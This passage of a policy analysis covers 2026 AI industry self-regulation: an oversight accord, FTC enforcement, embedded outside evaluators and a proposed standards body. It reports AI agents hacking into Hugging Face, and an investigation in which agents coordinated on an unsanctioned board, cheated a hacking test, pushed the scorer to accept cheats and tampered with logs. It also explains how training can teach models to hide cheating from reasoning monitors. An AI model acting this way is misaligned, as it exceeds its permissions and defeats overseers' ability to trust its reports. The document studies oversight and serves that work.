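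If the auditor finds a serious flaw, the company must see that it is fixed. The Accord's opening says that companies should resolve issues "promptly", but the Accord sets no deadline and does not prohibit releasing the model in the meantime. In Desai's account of such a case, the developer itself decides whether the finding calls for more tests, repairs or limits on release. A company could fail its audit, inform its board, release the model two days after the failure and still claim to be complying as long as it was working on a repair.

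### The board committee

The fourth layer is an "independent committee of the board of directors". It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. Auditors can therefore report to someone other than the managers they are reviewing. Directors can also replace a chief executive, which auditors cannot do.

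The committee's members, written mandate and meeting dates would show that it exists, but its existence is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in 2024, two years before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. To judge whether the committee works, an outsider would need to see a decision that management disliked, such as a delayed launch, or at least a list of the auditor's findings with the date the company dealt with each. The Accord does not define "independent" here either. A director with no job at the company may still be a friend of its founder or have a large stake in its growth.

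Securities rules could make this layer easier to see. According to Crowell & Moring, an advisory committee recommended in 2025 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission require companies that issue securities to disclose how their boards oversee AI. Some of the facts would then appear in documents that companies are legally answerable for.

### Regular meetings and possible legislation

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". Either these meetings or the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could supply the missing audit standard. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

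The accord says only that "over time" it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into laws or regulations, and the companies commit to them whether or not that happens. Crowell & Moring read this as declining to support legislation now. A federal AI bill stalled in the Senate on the day of the signing. Some states are moving faster. Illinois requires safety audits, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, which could fill part of the gap that Desai describes.

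### The dates set in December

The Accord contained no deadlines, but members of the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the six companies at a meeting on 3 December. CNA quotes part of the White House statement, and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a longer passage about the technical controls. Neither article names an auditor that any of the companies has hired.

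| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | What outsiders could look for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | The name of its head and a list of its powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and the scope of the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | The text of the standards |
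| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have a board committee meet and review compliance | The date of the meeting and a summary of the review |

The companies have to announce only the roadmap, so they could meet all the other dates without outsiders knowing. In September they promised to implement controls, but in December they promised only to announce, by the end of the year, a roadmap for when they would do so. The quoted parts of the statement give no date by which the controls must work or the first audit must be finished.

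The auditors will start a month before the minimum standards are due, which could help if the companies let them comment on the drafts. But an auditor who helps write a standard and then audits against it has the kind of conflict of interest that worries Desai. It is also unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each. Six separate minimums would make the audits almost impossible to compare.

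The task force is the closest thing the Accord has to a supervisor. At the signing, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring list its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The companies' last deadline is the day before, so the task force could include in its report which companies met their deadlines.

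The task force is not required to do this. Its stated purpose is to coordinate the government's effort to keep America in the lead, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes it as aimed more at helping the industry than at regulating it. It has still turned an undated promise into five dated ones within about two months. The Biden White House's 2023 pledges had no comparable schedule.

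### Suing over a broken promise

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and none of its clauses gives anyone the right to sue. But the companies made their promises in public, and Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC can enforce that ban against a company whose conduct contradicts its public statements.

Under the policy the FTC has followed since 1983, it has to show three things to establish deception: the company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead; the people misled were behaving reasonably; and the matter was material, meaning it was likely to affect what they bought or did. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

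A company's legal exposure depends heavily on how it words its statements, as three invented examples show. "We have robust controls" is close to ordinary boasting, and the FTC would struggle to prove it false. "We will aim to have our board committee meet by 31 January" states an intention, so a missed meeting would not prove it false. "An independent auditor tests our controls every quarter" is a factual claim that is false if no auditor came. The Accord consists mostly of statements like the first two. As companies report that they have met the December deadlines, they will have to make more statements like the third, and their legal exposure will grow.

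The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. A business that lets an AI agent into its computer systems plausibly cares whether someone has audited the agent's maker. It is less obvious that a person who uses a chatbot for recipes chose it because of a promise about biosecurity. The Accord's wording might help the FTC, since it refers to developing AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public".

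These cases usually end in a consent order, in which the company promises to stop the deception and often accepts outside assessments, typically for 20 years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company then breaks the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's main way of winning refunds for consumers directly in federal court.

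Meta has been through this process. In 2012, when it was still called Facebook, it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users, including a charge that it had falsely claimed to have certified the security of certain apps. It paid no fine but accepted 20 years of outside privacy audits. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the 2012 settlement order. That seven-year delay is long compared with the pace of AI development, since OpenAI had not yet released GPT-3 seven years before the Accord.

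Enforcement can also discourage companies from promising anything specific. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so nobody can accuse them of breaking the Accord. The ban on unfair practices partly makes up for this, because it applies even to companies that have promised nothing. To enforce it, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The agency has enforced the ban against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

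### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC was already investigating AI companies when the six signed. It confirmed the inquiry the next day, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) dates its start to the summer. According to a Reuters report cited in NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, Ferguson began it before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The inquiry therefore did not begin as a way to enforce the Accord, but it may show how the agency would enforce it.

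Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop* that the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October. Each is more than 50 pages long and demands records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also plans to question senior executives. Its staff can check the companies' marketing claims against their incident records. A company can refuse a request from an auditor under the Accord, but it must answer a subpoena or fight it in court. The public may still learn little, because the FTC generally keeps such records confidential unless it brings a case.

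The inquiry also covers METR, one of the two outside reviewers of the Hugging Face incident (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). An evaluator that has to hand over its files may be more careful about what it certifies, though some groups may decide the work is not worth the legal risk.

By early October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in real hacks. But he also helps lead the task force managing the Accord, so he shares responsibility for making it look like a success while being the official best placed to punish a broken promise. States can act without him under their own consumer-protection laws.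 Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws on 14 October, in a case about young users and mental health.

### A common baseline or a pledge without penalty

Supporters see the Accord as the moment when fierce rivals accepted the same minimum standards. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of audit and review. In ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson described the Accord more modestly as a voluntary statement of principles that "sets forth expectations". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord is meant to balance regulation with room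 for innovation, including in safety.

His colleague Robin Jia is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents, and expects the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm. Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start", and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The Associated Press found that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them.

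The supporters are right that the common baseline's provisions on auditors and board committees are new, and that it includes xAI, which never signed the 2023 pledges. Their case is strongest for the inexpensive parts of the Accord. An audit costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so the embarrassment of being the only one of six companies without an auditor may well be enough to make a company hire one. But delaying a valuable model because of a bad audit could hurt a company far more than embarrassment would. Jia and Pascal are more persuasive on this point, because the Accord requires neither the delay nor publication of the audit.

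## Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, 17 days before he signed the Accord, Anthropic's chief executive called on every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). This is a more specific kind of outside check than the Accord's auditor. The embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. In the plan's two further steps, companies and then governments would agree to slow down, and Amodei regards the evaluators as the way to verify any such agreement.

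Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman replied that it was a good idea and that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since carried out the promise very differently. How much the difference matters depends on what an evaluator needs to check, because each level of access lets evaluators verify different pledges.

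| Access to | Pledges an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | It refuses dangerous requests; its images carry a watermark | Anything the company does before release |
| The model before release | Outsiders tested it in time; its capabilities are below a threshold | How the company uses it internally |
| Internal logs and staff | Monitoring covers internal work; managers act on warnings | What training rewarded |
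| The training process | Graders and training data follow the stated rules | Runs or records that the company leaves out |

### Testing the model itself

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models. Some of the usual outer safeguards were relaxed, which gave the companies slightly more access than anyone with an account has. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including planning attacks. It also judged that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

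A rival has the expertise to test a model well and a reason to look hard for flaws, and Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 suggests that the exercise was more than an attempt to make a competitor look bad. But both companies cautioned that the comparisons were inexact, partly because each knew its own models much better. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the results came out in August. Neither company learned how the other trained its models, and competitors are unlikely to share that information.

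Government institutes have less of a conflict of interest, and they can sometimes test a model before customers get it. In August 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that the US AI Safety Institute would receive OpenAI's next model early. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that month with the institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI has a similar voluntary agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute.

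OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one result of this work. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two security flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

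Early access lets evaluators check the central Seoul promise, that a company will not release a model above a threshold without adequate safeguards. It can't show how the company has already used the model internally. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. Records of ordinary use help with both problems.

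### Six days at OpenAI

When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, and tried to indicate which conclusions rested on this evidence. Its investigation after the Hugging Face break-in went further because the investigators worked inside OpenAI. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days there, according to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to spend two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to address limitations in the data.

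*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes that were using an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the hacking test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. Since the agents already had a way to get answers, much of this later effort went into getting away with cheating.

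The investigators acknowledged limits to their work. OpenAI had set the seven-day window, and the agreed scope excluded the root causes of the behaviour. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so the investigators could not question it or test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes from their report. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident.

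OpenAI could redact the report. The investigators stated at the top that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement tells readers how much the redactions matter without revealing secrets, and a company would find it awkward to forbid one.

The investigation could establish what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's training had encouraged it. METR had argued in July that investigators of serious incidents should examine that question. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to trace the worst ones back to the models' training and deployment.

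### A pledge that only training records can confirm

Suppose several developers pledge that their automated graders will not see a model's written reasoning during training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating or deception. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's many attempts at a task, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. If the grader penalises reasoning such as "I will fake the test result", the model can raise its score either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that such penalties can produce the second outcome, so a developer that trains this way may lose the ability to detect cheating by monitoring the reasoning.

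Suppose an outside evaluator reads 10,000 samples of the finished model's reasoning and finds no mention of cheating. The model may never consider cheating, or it may have learned not to mention it, and reading another 10,000 samples would not show which. If the evaluator caught the model cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning, that would be a warning sign, but not proof that the company broke its pledge, since models also leave things out of their written reasoning for other reasons.

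To check the pledge, an evaluator would need:

- a complete list of the training runs and practice tasks that went into the model, including any earlier models whose output became training data;
- the code and instructions of every grader, with the history of changes;
- logs of the text that each grader actually received;
- the rules for filtering training data, because throwing out attempts with suspicious reasoning can have much the same effect as marking them down;
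- saved copies of the model from different stages of training, to see whether talk of cheating disappeared while the cheating continued;
- records of accidental breaches, and permission to ask the engineers about them.

Reading a random sample of attempts would be a poor substitute for reading the code. If one task in 500 passes the reasoning to its grader by mistake, and all tasks contribute equally, a sample of 100 attempts has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. A search through all 500 graders should find it. The hardest part is knowing that the list of 500 is complete. Records of computing use help because a training run missing from the list still used processors. Talking to staff who remember the run also helps.

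The pledge also needs careful wording. Under "Graders do not see the reasoning", a company could still use a data filter that reads the reasoning, or a grader that reads a summary of it in the final answer. A better version would prohibit any score or filter used in training from depending on the reasoning, and would require the company to disclose any accidental exposure and how many attempts it affected.

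### What the two companies have set up

Anthropic announced in mid-October that METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. With this access, METR could probably check most of the grader pledge, because it can establish what a grader reads without knowing the model's design.

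Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

OpenAI followed on 16 November by making agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review the quality and coverage of some of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to OpenAI's list, quoted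 in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive materials including source code, training data and saved copies of models, "based on what each evaluation needs".

The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted differ most in the evaluators' freedom to choose their subject and to publish.

| | Length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
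| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Four questions about models that subvert oversight | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Alignment tests run late in training | No public results about models used only internally |

Apollo's assignment is closest to the grader example. Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. It will receive "relevant" training data and records of interventions in training. Apollo could check the pledge if this material covers every grader, but if OpenAI selects what to share, Apollo can vouch only for what it saw.

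Altman's promise was therefore still unfulfilled in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the projects and the choice of partners but points out that the engagements are short, that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and that none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main job in Amodei's proposal. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope is narrower than METR proposed. In its announcement, the company linked the work to the Accord, which requires much less than Altman did.

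OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The reply is reasonable for a pilot two months after the pledge, though by then Anthropic had granted broader access. Outsiders can see the shortfall because the evaluators publish their terms, so a promise to admit evaluators is much easier to check than most of the promises those evaluators are there to examine.

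### Can a guest be independent?

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and says they should not hold equity in the company they assess.

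METR is in a stronger position because it can afford to lose a client. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it can't do this work without access, which the company controls. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and fear of this could lead it to soften the first report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols that provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but these address personal ties rather than the evaluator's dependence on its host. A fixed term that the company cannot cut short would do more to reduce that dependence, as would letting someone else choose the evaluator.

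Trade secrets are a more legitimate reason for limits. The training code that an evaluator needs to read could also save a competitor months of work, and hackers target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on company hardware reduces this risk without hiding anything from them. Redaction keeps secrets out of what is published, and the right to dispute redactions discourages companies from abusing them.

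OpenAI's limits on conversations are harder to justify on these grounds. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can ask to speak to others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. It cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a grader had read the models' reasoning for a week, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Requiring confirmation guards against error and rumour, but an employee with bad news has good reason to stay silent if the employer must join the conversation. Three safety researchers OpenAI recently dismissed, ostensibly over information shared in an outside collaboration, have said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide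 things.

There may also be too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team of that size to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports his view. Analysing about a week of agent activity took roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing at OpenAI's public prices, and three people still could not check it all.

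A small team can still deter breaches if the company cannot predict where it will look. In the worked example of the two labs, a detection probability of 0.4 was enough when the penalty was 5. Six people who can open any log may come closer to that probability than 60 who must stay within an agreed topic, because a company can keep its problems out of a topic it helped choose. By this measure, OpenAI's restrictions on scope matter more than the number of assessors.

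Krell also questions the comparison with banking, which Amodei and Anthropic both use. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. These examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot make them leave. Even so, the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. METR cannot make Anthropic fix anything and can only publish what it finds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which could make it illegal for a company to shut them out.

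## A shared standards body for frontier developers

METR and Apollo Research each work under terms agreed with one company, so clean reports on Anthropic and OpenAI may mean different things. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would set common terms. Joining would be voluntary, as signing the Seoul pledge was, but a member would no longer decide alone what its promises require.

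### From a public proposal to a private plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, urged the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight and funded mostly by industry. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as frontier, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. The body would later write its own secret tests so that developers could not tune their models to pass. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in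 the US market.

Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He also described a recent "wake-up call" in June, when the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. The company then negotiated for two and a half weeks without an established procedure. A developer that fears another such order has a commercial reason to want predictable tests. Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power, from the agency's first day, to block a release, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports.

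The proposal quickly won support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who endorsed it and reports that Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a version overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities markets. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives a fuller account of the same leak and attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

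### What the companies have confirmed

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and that the idea grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis has continued to promote the proposal in public. Nearly all the more specific details come from unnamed people, who told The Information in late September that the body would launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The Information's earlier report, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, says the talks began before Amodei's essay of 12 September.

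As 李 relays the plan, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out what the companies' existing voluntary commitments require in practice;
- set qualifications for auditors and certify those who meet them.

The last task would fill the gap on auditors' qualifications that Desai found in the Accord. Dünya's Turkish account, *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*, adds that the incident rules would define which events count as serious and what a company must disclose about them.

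The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The government's CAISI already does some of this, but some members doubt that it has the resources to keep up. People under discussion for the leading posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, though nobody had yet approached some of them. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, was a possible scientific adviser. She is clearly qualified, but METR already evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, and if she advised SAFA, which certifies evaluators, she should not have a say in certifying METR.

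By early December the companies had apparently not announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive. The earlier of the two reported dates, the end of 2026, was less than a month away. Hassabis had stopped running Google's AI work in August. He remains chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 30 November he endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on keeping humans in control of AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

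SAFA may also face competition from California. On 18 November the state's governor released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists these recommendations and a new state registry for AI auditors, which would overlap with SAFA's plan to certify auditors.

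### What FINRA can do and a private body cannot

Hassabis takes as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation, through which an industry writes rules for its own members and applies them. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by members' fees, that licenses people who sell securities and monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading.

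FINRA's power over brokers comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, under which nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public must join it. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms, and a member that refuses to hand over documents or testify can lose its right to trade. FINRA can also fine or suspend members. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rule changes and can overturn its penalties, and a firm that loses there can appeal to a federal court. In November 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because letting a private body do so was probably unconstitutional.

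| | FINRA | SAFA without a law behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public | Nobody |
| Access to records | Members must produce documents and testify | Whatever each member's contract allows |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | Whatever members accept by contract |
| Outside review | The SEC, then the federal courts | Courts could enforce contracts, but no agency would approve the rules |
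| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Not announced |

The first row weakens all the others. A broker expelled from FINRA can no longer do business with the public, while a developer expelled from SAFA could still release its next model. In the worked example of the two labs, a lab gained 2 by breaking a pledge, so the expected penalty had to be at least 2. But a member that is free to leave will never accept a penalty larger than what it would lose by leaving. If the embarrassment of leaving amounts to a loss of 1, a fine of 20 deters no more than a fine of 1, and the pledge fails even if SAFA detects every breach.

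Members could make leaving more expensive. Each could pay a large deposit on joining and forfeit it for a serious breach or an early exit. Customers and insurers could also insist on certification. American nuclear operators set up a private inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and its ratings affect what they pay for insurance. (They also have a government regulator that can close a plant, which probably makes them more attentive to the private one.)

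Access to models is a separate problem. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom are former government AI officials, point out that developers now grant outside testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time. They propose one multi-year agreement covering both funding and access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The agreement would also cover models that a company uses only internally. This matters because a review in the 30 days before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

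A self-regulator with legal powers may not use them. Kahn cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy that works with securities litigators found at least 13 that it thought qualified. SAFA would depend on far fewer members for its income, so it would have more reason to avoid upsetting any one of them. Nguyen and colleagues compare the problem to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies selling bonds paid for the ratings. They propose letting industry money pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the standards.

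### Accepting a rule that others helped to write

A SAFA member would promise to follow a common rule and accept someone else's interpretation of it, whereas a Seoul signatory judges itself by its own thresholds. Suppose a developer finds that one of its agents spent ten minutes on another company's server and took nothing. Under its own policy, the developer might decide that this was too minor to report. If the common rule covered any unauthorised access to an outside system, the developer would have to report it, and not reporting it would clearly be a breach once the incident came to light.

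How much independence a company gives up by joining SAFA depends on how SAFA makes decisions. For example, three founding companies might want outsiders to have at least 10, 20 and 30 days respectively with each new model, and none might be willing to vote for more than it wants. If all three must agree, the minimum will be 10 days. If a majority is enough, it will be 20, and the company that wanted 10 will have to accept a rule it voted against. A board with an independent majority could choose 30 or more. A company that can veto SAFA's rules has promised much less than the word "authority" suggests, so the voting rules will be among the first things to look for in a charter.

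The same companies already belong to a less demanding body, the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one member discovers a new way to trick models into giving dangerous advice, it can warn the others before attackers use the method on their models. Everyone gains from such warnings, so sharing can work reasonably well without penalties. But members do not have to act on the warnings they receive, and the forum does not decide whether a member's model is safe enough to release.

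SAFA would need to make judgments of that kind, or at least write the rules for the people who do. Not everyone close to the forum thinks another body will help. According to 李, one person involved in the forum's work thinks companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution. The companies could answer this concern by publishing, for each model, whether they submitted it for testing, who tested it and whether it met the standard. Outsiders could then see when a company had refused to submit a model, which they can't do when members only exchange information privately.

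### Gomez's objection: who writes the rules

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, disputes who should write them, who may take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Antitrust law determines whether competitors may set such standards together.

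Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer. Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues examined, so standards based on the largest developers' practice would probably require more change from Cohere than from those developers. But his worry about costs is sound. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10 per cent for one earning $200 million. In remarks quoted by Ya Libnan, David Sacks made a similar point about fixed costs when he attacked Amodei's proposals for legislation. He had been friendlier to a FINRA-style body in July, although an audit costs a small company about the same whether a law or a private rulebook requires it.

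Hassabis's framework partly answers Gomez's objection. It would exempt any model below the frontier, including those of start-ups, and put open-source representatives on the board. But the exemption would end just as a smaller company became a serious competitor. Meta and many developers of open models are also expected to fall outside SAFA's first round of assessments, according to 李. That would spare them the early costs, but they could later have to meet standards they had no part in writing. Gomez's objection would be much weaker if SAFA gave challengers votes from the start and charged fees in proportion to revenue.

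### Zuckerberg's objection: each company answers for its own products

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for making its own products safe, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Huang similarly sees safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve. There is a good case for leaving safety to individual companies. A company with full responsibility cannot excuse a failure by pointing to a certificate. Several companies trying different methods may also discover a better one, whereas a mistake in a common standard can affect everyone who follows it.

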